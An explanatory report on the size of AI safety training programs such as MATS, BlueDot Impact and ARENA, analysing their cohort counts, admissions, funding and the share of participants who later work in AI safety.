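# How many people AI safety training programs train, and how many go on to work in the field

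## What are these programs, and what does it mean to count their output?

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work on the risks of artificial intelligence. The best known are MATS, a mentored research fellowship in Berkeley and London; BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses; and ARENA, a short engineering bootcamp in London. Together they take in far more people a year than in 2021, and all three publish figures on their participants and what they did afterward.

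AI safety work is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its technical research areas evaluating what a system can do and verifying that it works as specified. Funders pay for training because they want more people doing AI safety work. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invites projects that bring new talent into the field in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, and gives BlueDot's courses and MATS as examples of past grants. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that makes these grants, sets out the usual argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building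 work* (2026). Someone with a little spare time can use it to do safety research or to get an equally talented friend to make a lifelong career of it, and the friend's career would contribute much more than those few hours of research. Bergal adds that the argument depends on how good the person's own research would have been and on how easily anyone can change another person's career. Figures on participants and the jobs they take are relevant to how easily careers can be changed.

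### MATS, BlueDot and ARENA

MATS began in late 2021 as a six-week trial run by SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, in which one researcher, Evan Hubinger, mentored all the participants. The name then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS is now an independent nonprofit whose mentors come from AI companies, research groups and policy organizations. It calls its participants fellows, but used to call them scholars.

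A fellow does research full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. The cohort (the group that starts and finishes together) in MATS's *Autumn 2026* ran for ten weeks, from late September to early December. The winter 2027 cohort will run for twelve, at 40 hours a week. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows should expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps the project progress. MATS pays a stipend of $1,600 a week and covers travel, housing and weekday meals.

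After those weeks, which are the main phase, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply. In a post for summer 2026 applicants, MATS said that roughly three quarters of fellows continue, and estimated that the extension makes up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. The same person can therefore appear in MATS's counts for both phases, and in two calendar years.

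Admission to MATS takes months. For winter 2027, applicants had to submit written answers and two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, took standardized assessments of research taste and coding. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Mentors then reviewed and ranked the remaining candidates, often after giving them interviews and work tests. Candidates ranked mentors too, and MATS used both sets of rankings to match them. Applicants don't need experience in AI safety, but the format suits people who can run a research project with a good deal of independence and is a poor fit for anyone who wants structured coursework.

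BlueDot Impact is for people earlier in their careers. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, it started in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. A local effective altruism group, EA Cambridge, turned the idea into an online program on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. According to Richard Ngo's *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo designed the curriculum and Dewi Erwan ran the program. The program's team founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to concentrate on courses. AGI Safety Fundamentals later became AI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot has since split the material among several courses.

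The format has changed along with the names. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes a course that ran from February to April 2023, with eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, at about four hours a week. Most newcomers now begin with BlueDot's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks. For each of the five units, they spend three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. The course is free, and people who complete it get a certificate. BlueDot's other courses run up to 40 hours and cover technical safety, governance and biosecurity, so a total for all of BlueDot includes some people who came to study biosecurity rather than AI.

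BlueDot Impact wants mid-career professionals who might redirect their skills, people already heading for safety or governance jobs, and newcomers with serious intentions. Its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* reports that BlueDot rejects more than half of applications and looks for signs of action and effort more than an impressive CV. BlueDot also offers a 90-minute introduction for people new to the subject, grants, and in-person programs. Whether a published total includes any of these depends on what BlueDot meant by "trained" at the time.

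ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical safety jobs. Callum McDougall founded it, and its staff based the early curriculum partly on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton and partly on a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, a safety research group. The five-week program takes place in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organizations. The first week is an optional review of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on the internal workings of language models, on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and on model evaluations, mostly coding in pairs, and finish with a week-long project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food.

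Applicants to ARENA fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. Roughly one in twenty got a place in the May–June 2026 round. ARENA expects applicants to know Python well, have some university mathematics and have a clear idea of how they might contribute to safety research. In its report on the previous round, ARENA described itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

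### Why the participants do not add up

A BlueDot participant spends 25 to 40 hours on a course. A MATS fellow spends 400 to 480 hours on the main phase alone, ten to nineteen times as much, and a six-month extension adds about 1,000 more. One of ARENA's early rounds aimed for at least 240 hours per person. BlueDot tells prospective students that its 40-hour course, *Frontier AI Governance*, doesn't include a full-time research placement, unlike the field's fellowships. A combined total of participants will mostly reflect the size of the online courses.

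Hours are only a rough measure of how much a program affects someone. A 25-hour course could persuade an experienced civil servant to change jobs, while twelve weeks of research could only confirm a plan that a doctoral student made years ago. The longer programs, MATS and ARENA, also pick people who already look capable of technical or research work, while BlueDot takes many who are still deciding whether to enter the field. A larger share of MATS fellows than of BlueDot participants would therefore probably hold safety jobs a year later even if neither program had taught them anything.

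Some people also attend more than one program. In 2022 SERI wanted MATS applicants to know the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals, and ARENA advertises that some of its alumni have become MATS fellows. A person who takes a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then MATS adds three to the combined throughput (the number of people who pass through in a given period, usually a year). If that person gets a safety job, all three programs can list it among their results.

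### Where in the process to count

Even within one program, the number depends on the stage at which someone counts. Some applicants get offers, and those who then begin the program are starters. Finishers are the starters who stay to the end. The program may later send out a survey, and some of the respondents report that they work in AI safety.

Real cohorts don't always fit this sequence. ARENA's report on its May and June 2026 round gives one figure for offers in the summary and a higher one for people selected in the body, where it also notes that some of those selected could not attend. Its survey results cover only the people who finished, so they leave out a participant who left partway through. The previous round included a few people ARENA had accepted from earlier applications, so not everyone who started had applied to that round. These differences matter little for a program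 with a few dozen places, but the gap between starting and finishing could be large for one that enrolls thousands of people online.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a program and 100 get offers. Of these, 95 start and 85 finish. A year later, the program surveys the 85 finishers. 60 of them answer, and 48 of those 60 work in AI safety.

| Stage (invented cohort) | People | The 48 as a share of this group |
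|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 5% |
| Got an offer | 100 | 48% |
| Started | 95 | 51% |
| Finished | 85 | 56% |
| Answered the survey | 60 | 80% |

Every percentage in the right-hand column describes the same 48 people as a share of a different group. Each is a placement share, the percentage of a stated group of participants (or, in the top rows, of applicants or people with offers) who work in AI safety at a stated later date. Someone deciding whether to fund the program would probably want the share of starters, since the people who drop out cost money too. The share of applicants mostly measures selectivity. If the program advertised more widely and drew 2,000 applications for the same places, that share would fall by half with no change in anyone's career.

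The 48 also depends on what the program counts as safety work, so two programs whose participants had identical careers could report different shares. A permanent research job clearly qualifies, but a second fellowship, a doctorate on a related topic or a few months of independent research might not. When ARENA sorted its summer 2026 participants by what they were doing on arrival, its category for AI safety work and fellowships included independent researchers and people who had recently finished another training program. On its website, BlueDot Impact instead counts "impactful roles" within six months of a course.

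### Silence, causes and competition for jobs

The response rate is the percentage of people sent a survey who answered it. In the invented cohort it is 60 out of 85, or 71%, which leaves 25 finishers whose jobs are unknown. The true share of finishers working in safety is therefore between 56%, if none of the 25 do, and 86%, if all of them do. People who left the field may well have less reason to answer an email from their old program, so the true share could easily be below the 80% found among respondents. If the 25 work in safety at half the respondents' rate, the share of all finishers is 68%. The 51% for starters is a minimum, because it counts everyone without a recorded answer, including the ten who dropped out, as working elsewhere.

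Even a survey with accurate answers from every participant would show only where people ended up. The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what its participants did and what they would have done without it. A programmer might sign a contract with a safety team in March, attend a bootcamp in May and start the job in September. She would count among the 48, and the bootcamp may have made her better at her work, but it had no effect on whether she works in safety, because she would have had the job anyway. If 30 of the 48 were in her position, the program would have moved 18 people into the field, or 19% of those who started it. A program can also bring someone into the field a year earlier than they would otherwise have entered, which gives the field an extra year of work.

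Displacement, which concerns the field as a whole, happens when a graduate takes a job that another suitable person would otherwise have filled. Suppose a safety organization has one opening and two good candidates, and it hires the one who has just finished a fellowship because of what she learned there. The fellowship had a counterfactual effect on her, since she would otherwise have stayed in her old job. But if the other candidate goes back to ordinary software work, the field has the same number of people as it would have had without the program, though perhaps a slightly better one in that post. If the other candidate instead takes a safety job that would have stayed vacant, the field has grown by one.

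## How many people have the programs trained each year?

MATS took 31 fellows in summer 2022 and planned for 120 in summer 2026. BlueDot Impact counts 400 participants in 2022 and more than 10,000 in total by late 2026. ARENA has taken about 30 people per round since 2024. MATS's numbers are good enough to track each cohort, but BlueDot's are much rougher and some contradict each other.

### MATS by cohort

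Until 2026 MATS ran a winter and a summer cohort each year. It added its first autumn cohort in 2026, as part of what it described as a shift to three fellowships a year. The table counts only places in the main phase. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | – | 1 | – |
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | – |
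| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | – |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 |
| Winter 2024–25 | about 80 (expected) | – | 878 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1,296 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 2,210 |
| Autumn 2026 | – | – | – |

Some of the counts are more certain than others. MATS gives exact counts for summer 2022, which it calls its first full-scale program, and for the following winter. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports 63 scholars and 20 mentors. MATS also gave its counts for summer 2025 and for winter 2026 (MATS, 2026) after those cohorts had finished. The figure of 90 for summer 2024 is approximate and comes from an alumni profile, MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*. For winter 2024–25, MATS expected about 80 scholars when it was choosing mentors, and in March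 2025 MATS (2025) put each of its last two programs at roughly 80 to 90. The summer 2026 row shows what MATS announced in advance. For autumn 2026, MATS lists dates and research tracks but no cohort size.

The figure of 60 for summer 2023 counts the people in MATS's research phase, ten of whom were remote. MATS had admitted 69 people to a four-week training phase, after which some mentors made a second selection. Counting everyone admitted to the training phase would make the cohort 15% larger.

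A later survey allows a rough estimate of the pilot's size. According to MATS, the 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni of its first four programs, which implies about 156 alumni. The three cohorts after the pilot had 149 places in total. That leaves about seven people for the pilot, or a few more if some of its members returned for a later cohort.

MATS had 118 places in 2023, about 153 in 2024 and about 178 in 2025, counting each winter cohort in the year it ended. The number of places grew by 30% and then 16%, or 23% a year on average. The winter and summer 2026 cohorts add up to 207 places if the summer cohort filled up, already 16% more than in all of 2025. If the autumn cohort was as large as the winter one, the 2026 total would be 294, 65% more than in 2025. Most of that increase would come from running a third cohort rather than from making the cohorts bigger.

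The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. In summer 2022 there were more than four fellows per mentor. By summer 2025 there were 1.7, and the plan for summer 2026 was 1.2. The ratio has fallen partly because researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI now pitch projects to a shared pool of fellows and often supervise them jointly, so one project may have two or three mentors. The number of fellows also varies widely between mentors. Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models), had worked with about 60 fellows by the time MATS advertised the summer 2026 program, or about a tenth of everyone who has taken part.

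### MATS's own totals

MATS also publishes running totals, which don't match the sum of its cohorts. The right-hand column below shows the sum of the places in the first table, counting seven for the pilot.

| Date of MATS's total | MATS's total | Sum of cohort places |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 344 | about 310 |
| Late 2025 | 446 | about 490 |
| January 2026 | over 500 | about 570, with winter 2026 |
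| May 2026 | 527 | about 570 |
| September 2026 | 631 | about 690, with summer 2026 |

In late 2025 MATS announced 446 fellows for its first four years, about 40 fewer than the places it had filled. At least some of the gap comes from repeat attendance, since someone who attends two cohorts fills two places but counts as one fellow. MATS names one such person, Thomas Larsen, who worked with one mentor in the summer 2022 cohort and another the following winter. Repeats may not account for the whole gap, because some of the cohort sizes are approximate and MATS may leave out people who withdrew early.

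The gap has grown roughly in proportion to MATS. It was about 8% of places in late 2025, 8% in May 2026 and 9% in September, when the total reached 631. A steady share of either returning fellows or dropouts in each cohort would produce that pattern. The September gap could also mean that the summer cohort fell a little short of 120.

In January 2026, MATS wrote of more than 500 researchers, only weeks after announcing 446. The higher figure probably includes the winter cohort, which had just begun. Adding its 87 fellows to the 446 gives 533.

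In November 2024, MATS counted 344 scholars, about 35 more than the number of places in all its cohorts up to that point. The next two cohorts had about 178 places, but the total rose by only 102. MATS must have changed what it was counting. The 2024 total may have included people who took part only in a training phase, like the nine who left after it in 2023. The cohort sizes are therefore a better guide to growth over time than the totals.

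### Mentors, money and applicants

In its summer 2023 retrospective, MATS named mentor time as its main constraint. Only about two of the people who offered to mentor that summer didn't get a place. The budget also capped the number of scholars, so MATS divided them among mentors according to where one more would add the most value. An experienced mentor who wanted four scholars might get all four before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar could come ahead of an experienced mentor's eighth.

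The shortage of mentors has since eased. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 scholars, almost three times as many as MATS expected to take. In summer 2025, 115 applied and 57 mentored. Governance mentors were still scarce, at least in 2024. MATS staff wrote that they had approached 25 researchers in AI governance and policy before that year's summer and winter programs, and that seven more had expressed interest as a result. They thought other fellowships, including those at RAND and GovAI, were already making good use of the people available.

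Funding now seems to limit growth. The same staff said in 2024 that it wasn't limiting their plans for that summer. When MATS was raising money for 2026, Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, said it was well funded by Coefficient Giving but wanted more for cohorts of 120 and an additional autumn program. Each extra fellow would cost $40,800, so going from the 98 fellows of summer 2025 to 120 would cost about $900,000 per cohort. An additional cohort of 87 would cost about $3.5 million if the cost per fellow were the same.

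Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of applicants to MATS grew almost fivefold, while the number of places doubled. The application counts from summer 2024 onward come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, one of 31 unsigned analyses on a website separate from MATS's own. The overview of these analyses, MATS (2026), is dated May 10, 2026 and describes the data as MATS's records on five cohorts. One check from outside this set is a 2024 chart by MATS staff of the research interests of 1,331 applicants, most or all of whom applied for that summer. That number is reasonably close to the 1,184 completed applications counted for summer 2024.

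MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a count for every stage of admissions for summer 2026. Excluding duplicates, 2,203 people applied. Of these, 1,991 passed a first screen, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. Mentors invited 519 to an interview or a work test, or otherwise considered them closely, and put 189 on their ranked lists. Of those, 126 people (5.7% of all applicants) received offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

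The waiting list suggests that MATS could have filled a cohort 50% larger with people its mentors were willing to rank, although mentors may have had doubts about some candidates they ranked as backups. Mentors left more than three quarters of the 804 off their lists. Few of them may have been good enough, but it could also be that a mentor with one place has little reason to rank ten people. In summer 2023, one mentor took nobody because no application met their standard.

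### BlueDot

BlueDot Impact reports in its year-by-year history that it launched its first AI safety course with 400 participants in 2022, then trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The entry for 2026 is "Trained over 10,000 people", but the top of the page gives the same number as the total for all years. The earlier numbers could also be running totals rather than annual counts, in which case fewer people were trained in 2023 and 2024 than those numbers suggest.

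| Period | BlueDot's figure | New participants, if the figures are annual | New participants, if they are running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 2023 | 900 | 900 | 500 |
| 2024 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| 2025 and 2026 together | over 10,000 in all | over 5,200 | over 6,500 |

A phrase like "Trained 900" more naturally refers to a single year than to a running total. If the figures are annual, the number of people trained roughly tripled each year from 2022 to 2024. It then averaged about 2,600 a year, a quarter less than in 2024, even though BlueDot began monthly courses in 2025. However, "over 10,000" may mean well over, and BlueDot would have needed about 11,800 participants by the end of 2026 to keep up its 2024 pace. If the figures are running totals, the number trained each year grew about two and a half times a year up to 2024 and has since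 averaged about 3,250, a quarter more than in 2024. BlueDot's published history therefore doesn't show whether its courses have grown or shrunk since 2024.

The 2021 row is empty because BlueDot's history has no number for that year. The 10,000 may or may not include people who took the online course before BlueDot became an organization.

Two other BlueDot documents conflict with the history. One is its 2023 report, in which BlueDot claimed more than 2,000 AI safety graduates since 2022. The history lists at most 1,300 participants for 2022 and 2023, including people on the biosecurity courses that BlueDot added in 2023. Counting graduates instead of participants can't explain the difference, because there should be fewer graduates. BlueDot may have used a wider definition in 2023, such as one that included people who studied its curriculum in local groups, but this is a guess. If the history's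 figures are running totals, the gap is larger, because the total by the end of 2023 is then only 900 people.

The sources also disagree, by a smaller margin, about BlueDot's 2022 course. BlueDot's study of the course counts 342 offers, while the history gives 400 participants, even though a course normally makes more offers than it has participants. The 400 might include facilitators or a second group of students, or it might have been rounded up. The 342 is the better denominator for calculating a rate for the course, because it counts a defined group of people.

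BlueDot can grow more easily than MATS because it needs much less expert time per person. In the current introductory course, a facilitator spends ten hours on calls with a group of about nine, or a little over an hour per participant. A MATS mentor who meets fellows one to one spends at least ten to twelve hours on each over the main phase. At nine to a group, 3,500 participants would form about 390 groups and need 3,900 hours of calls, about what two full-time employees work in a year. Preparation would take additional time. Finding and training that many good facilitators still takes substantial work, but it doesn't require several hundred senior researchers.

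The number of people BlueDot trains seems to depend more on how selective it chooses to be than on money. It turns away more than half of its applicants, and could double its intake by admitting everyone, though the discussions would be somewhat worse. It has raised $71 million in total, including $5 million in 2024 and $25 million in 2025, and has awarded $12.6 million of that in grants. It has 20 staff and plans to have 50 within a year.

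### ARENA

ARENA's in-person rounds have stayed about the same size.

| Round | Dates | In-person participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 3.0 | before September 2024 | – |
| 4.0 | September–October 2024 | 33 |
| 5.0 | April–May 2025 | 28 |
| 6.0 | September–October 2025 | 27 |
| 7.0 | January–February 2026 | 29 |
| 8.0 | May–June 2026 | – |

ARENA's two rounds in 2025 had 55 participants in total, less than a third of MATS's places that year. Only about one in twenty applicants got a place in ARENA's summer 2026 round, so a lack of applicants can't be the reason for its smaller size. A more likely reason is the in-person format, because a much larger class would need more office space and teaching staff. ARENA could also grow by adding rounds, as MATS did in 2026, but each round takes five weeks of teaching, plus time to choose participants.

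### Other fellowships, and an estimate for 2026

MATS is one of many AI safety research fellowships and describes itself as the largest. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, had 74 fellows in 2025. Pivotal's research fellowship in London has grown from 15 places to 38.

A May 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from research fellowships that year. The programs with known sizes would together have about 400 fellows, a fifth of the lower figure, if MATS had 294, GovAI had as many as in 2025 and Pivotal filled its 38 places.

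Most of the people in the estimate, at least 1,600, must therefore have come from other programs. That is 13 times the size of MATS's largest cohort and more than 40 times the size of Pivotal's. Full-time, in-person fellowships seem unlikely to have trained that many people, so the estimate probably includes many part-time and remote programs. If so, it combines full-time researchers with people who spent a few hours a week on a program, and it may count people twice if they completed two fellowships that year.

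## What share of participants goes on to work in AI safety?

MATS reports on its website that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI safety. BlueDot Impact reports that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of a course. ARENA surveys its participants on the last day, and six of the 26 who finished in June 2026 had a full-time safety job lined up. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a count from outside the programs, puts the share at around 80% across nine fellowships. The table below lists most of the published shares, with a dash where information is missing.

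| Source and date | Share | Of whom | Time since the program | Method | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, early to mid-2024 | 78% | 72 of about 156 alumni | about six months to two years | survey | alignment jobs, internships, independent research |
| MATS, December 2024 | 61% | 18 of 36 people in one extension | about five months | survey and interviews | full-time safety work |
| MATS, January 2026 | about 80% | alumni | – | – | work "directly in AI safety/security" |
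| MATS, November 2026 | 75% | pre-2026 alumni | – | – | work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security" |
| BlueDot, November 2026 | 25% | graduates | up to six months | – | "impactful roles" |
| Clay | about 80% | alumni among 647 LinkedIn profiles | varies | AI tools and personal judgment | no formal definition |

### What MATS alumni reported

The 2024 survey is the best documented of the six. MATS asked alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were currently doing, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% chose "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% chose "Conducting alignment research independently", which add up to the 78%.

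Independent research can mean a year on a grant or a few months of unpaid work between job applications, and MATS doesn't separate the two. It quotes some respondents' descriptions of their work but doesn't say which survey option each of them chose. One was doing a project at another training program, AI Safety Camp, and had recently finished an introductory fellowship. Another had returned to a doctorate and was trying to build it around an idea from MATS. A third was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. The 49% figure is a better measure of how many alumni had an employer in the field, though it includes interns.

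Of the 72 alumni who responded, about 56 were in alignment work of some kind, and about 35 of those had jobs or internships. The other 84 alumni didn't answer, so the share among all 156 depends on how many of them were also in alignment work.

| If the 84 who didn't answer were | Any alignment work | Jobs and internships only |
|---|---|---|
| never in such work | 36% | 22% |
| half as likely as respondents to be in it | 57% | 36% |
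| as likely as respondents | 78% | 49% |
| always in it | 90% | 76% |

The top and bottom rows are both implausible. Alumni who had left the field were probably less likely to answer the survey, though some busy researchers at AI companies may have ignored it too. The true share was therefore most likely between 57% and 78% for alignment work in general, and between 36% and 49% for jobs and internships.

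One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS first published a figure of 7%, or five people, and then corrected it. Two of the five had finished the program too late to be in the survey's scope, and two others answered in September 2024, after MATS had collected the data for its statistics. Including the two who answered late would give 3 of 74, or 4%, but MATS considers that figure misleading because several other alumni also answered late and aren't in the total. People on safety teams at the big AI companies generally chose the alignment category.

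Of all respondents to the MATS survey, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people. When asked how MATS had helped with these applications, 49% mentioned better research or technical skills and 38% mentioned a credential that employers recognize, while 8% said MATS had made no difference to their progress.

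The answers about research were more favorable. Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS. According to MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Since only 68% had published, the 78% must be a share of a smaller group, and it combines "possibly" with the much stronger "probably". One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, would not exist without MATS. Another found the experience slightly negative and said it had slowed their involvement in the field.

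Later in 2024, MATS followed up on the 36 people in an extension that ran from April to July. Eighteen of them took part in a survey and interviews about five months after it ended. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and four (22%) were doing some safety-related work. The earlier survey's categories didn't require full-time work, so its 78% is better compared with the combined 83%, and the two results are compatible. Because half the group didn't take part, the share of all 36 working full-time on safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

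At the follow-up, six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were pursuing doctorates and three had no paid work. MATS reports in its summary that 6%, or one person, worked at a technical safety organization, but writes further down that about 17% had found work at established organizations. The higher figure may include jobs outside the field, since one person had taken a technical job unrelated to safety at a leading AI company.

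MATS had chosen these people from 50 applicants based on their research plans, their mentors' endorsements and their success in getting outside funding. Even so, it found no clear case of someone who planned to join a leading AI company and then did. MATS called the unemployment a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program, and also pointed to a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of researchers who want them. The sample is tiny, and five months is a short time to find a research job. But a program can have a high placement share even when safety organizations hire few of its participants.

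### Counts that don't rely on a survey

In January 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and that around 10% had co-founded a safety organization or research team. By November, its website gave the share working in the field as 75% of pre-2026 alumni. MATS gives no method or number of people alongside the 80% or 75% figure.

The 80% figure most likely comes from a search of public profiles. When a reader of the 2024 survey asked how many alumni worked at the big AI companies, MATS staff replied that their survey data were incomplete, but that the information was usually public and they were separately researching where each person had ended up. Such a search would cover many people who never answer surveys, so an 80% share based on it would be better evidence than the 78% share of survey respondents. But someone, quite possibly a MATS employee,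 would still have to judge from job titles whether each person works on safety.

The 80% probably covers people who finished before 2025, just as the 75% covers people who finished before 2026. If so, having had less time to find work is a poor explanation for the drop. The newest alumni in each group would have finished the main phase in the summer before the cut-off, so they had about the same amount of time. Recent alumni also make up a smaller share of the later group. The 2024 cohorts had about half of all places through 2024 (153 of 309), while the 2025 cohorts had 37% of all places through 2025 (178 of 487).

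If the share among earlier alumni stayed at 80%, an overall share of 75% would mean that about 66% of the 2025 fellows were working in safety. Larger cohorts could have lowered the share if more graduates were competing for a limited number of jobs, and MATS had already noticed a shortage of positions in 2024. However, the number of program places grew by only 16% between 2024 and 2025. Weaker fellows are a less likely cause, because applications for the summer program grew faster than places.

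The drop could also have come entirely from earlier alumni leaving the field. If 80% of the 2025 fellows work in safety, the share among everyone before them must have fallen to 72%. Telling which of these happened would require separate shares for each cohort, which can't be worked out from MATS's overall percentages.

The definition may have changed too. MATS replaced "AI safety/security" with "AI alignment, transparency, and security", which closely follows its new name. It probably changed the wording for that reason and kept counting the same jobs, but read literally, the new wording is narrower and would exclude some of the policy, biosecurity and field-building work for which MATS now has its own tracks. Five percentage points is only about 24 of 487 people. Counting independent researchers more strictly could account for that many, and so could rounding if "approximately 80%" was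 really 78%. The change of wording and the growth in cohorts are documented, but there is no direct evidence that either one lowered the share.

Clay also used public profiles, collecting 647 from people who listed one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. He chose fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos Network, Apart Labs, PIBBS, Tarbell and IAPS. Talos and Tarbell focus on placing people in jobs, while most of the others focus on research. About a third of the profiles (218) came from MATS participants.

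Clay's best-supported finding is that 139 of the 647 fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterward, so 13 had done both. MATS tends to come late in the sequence, with 15% of its fellows having attended another program first and 7% going on to one afterward. ERA, which Clay had expected to be at a similar level, showed the reverse pattern, with 10% before and 20% after. The true rates are probably higher, because people are more likely to leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

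These repeat fellowships affect the placement share because a person who moves from one fellowship to the next is doing safety research and will probably count as working in the field, but has not yet found a job there. Clay thought it inefficient that over 10% of people did another fellowship afterward. A commenter replied that some people may need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers, while others need three.

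Clay's 80% is much less certain than his figures on repeat fellowships. He extracted the data with AI tools, then decided himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He warns that he did this very quickly, that his judgments were subjective and that readers should treat the result as an indication of direction, not a conclusion. When a commenter was surprised by the high share, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, about 30 people, were at leading AI companies but not explicitly on safety teams. That is higher than the 1.4% in capabilities work in MATS's survey, but the categories differ because someone at an AI company could work on policy or security without being on a safety team.

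Relying on LinkedIn data probably makes the 80% too high. Clay's data omits anyone who leaves the fellowship off their profile, and someone who went into finance has less reason to list it than someone applying for safety jobs. The data includes 218 MATS profiles, about half of the 446 fellows that MATS counted in late 2025. It also includes some people who were still in a fellowship, and they would raise the share if Clay counted them as working in safety.

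Clay noted that his result was in line with MATS's own analysis, but this agreement is weak support for either number. If MATS also worked from public profiles, both counts would miss the same people and require the same kind of judgment about job titles. Clay also said it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept as many people in the field as MATS does.

### Jobs at the end of a course, and six months later

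ARENA asks about jobs much sooner than MATS does. Nearly all of its participants fill in a survey on the last day of the five-week program. The table includes all the results ARENA has reported from these surveys since 2024.

| Round | Survey date | Participants | Already in safety on arrival | Confirmed full-time safety jobs | In a hiring process | Applying | Planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
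| 4.0 | October 2024 | 33 | – | 4 | – | 24, including those planning to | – |
| 5.0 | May 2025 | 28 | 8 | 8 | – | 13 | 6 |
| 6.0 | October 2025 | 27 | 1 | 4 | at least 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 7.0 | February 2026 | 29 | 3 | – | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| 8.0 | June 2026 | 26 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The categories can overlap. In round 6.0, ARENA found that one of the four people with a confirmed job was still applying for others or planning to. For 7.0, ARENA gives the number applying or planning to apply as 24 in one place and 25 in another, and mentions no confirmed jobs. The arrival column counts "AI alignment researchers" in round 5.0 but also includes people on fellowships in 8.0.

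Taking the 7.0 figure as zero, 22 of the 143 participants (15%) had a confirmed job when they left. At least half of them had secured it before the program began. ARENA reports that most of the eight in round 5.0 already had their offers and wanted the training to do those jobs better, and that all six jobs in round 8.0 were settled in advance. The two rounds with the most confirmed jobs also had the most people already in safety on arrival, which suggests that the number of jobs mainly reflects whom ARENA admitted.

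The other columns record intentions. ARENA described the 4.0 results as showing that most participants were actively pursuing safety careers, but that description fits people who only plan to apply, so it is weak evidence of who will get hired. The share from the June 2026 survey is 23% if it counts only people with confirmed jobs, and 96% if it also counts those who were applying or planned to apply. ARENA's participants also become more confident over the five weeks that safety is the right field for them. In the latest round, their average rating rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, but it may fall again after several months of rejections.

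These figures can't sensibly be compared with the shares MATS reports, because ARENA surveys participants at the end of the program. A participant who starts applying in the final week and is hired four months later has no job in ARENA's survey, but would count as a success in a survey two years on. Someone with a six-month contract could count as a success in ARENA's survey but have left the field by the time of a later one. ARENA's 15% therefore doesn't mean that its graduates do worse than MATS fellows. One advantage of surveying participants at the end is that they are still there to answer. ARENA could keep much of that advantage by contacting the same people again a year later.

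The 25% on BlueDot Impact's homepage covers "impactful" roles that graduates land in the six months after a course. These could be permanent jobs in AI safety, but they could also include fellowships, part-time work, volunteering or government jobs that involve AI only occasionally. Some may be in biosecurity rather than AI safety. BlueDot also gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field, and doesn't say whether living on one counts as landing a role.

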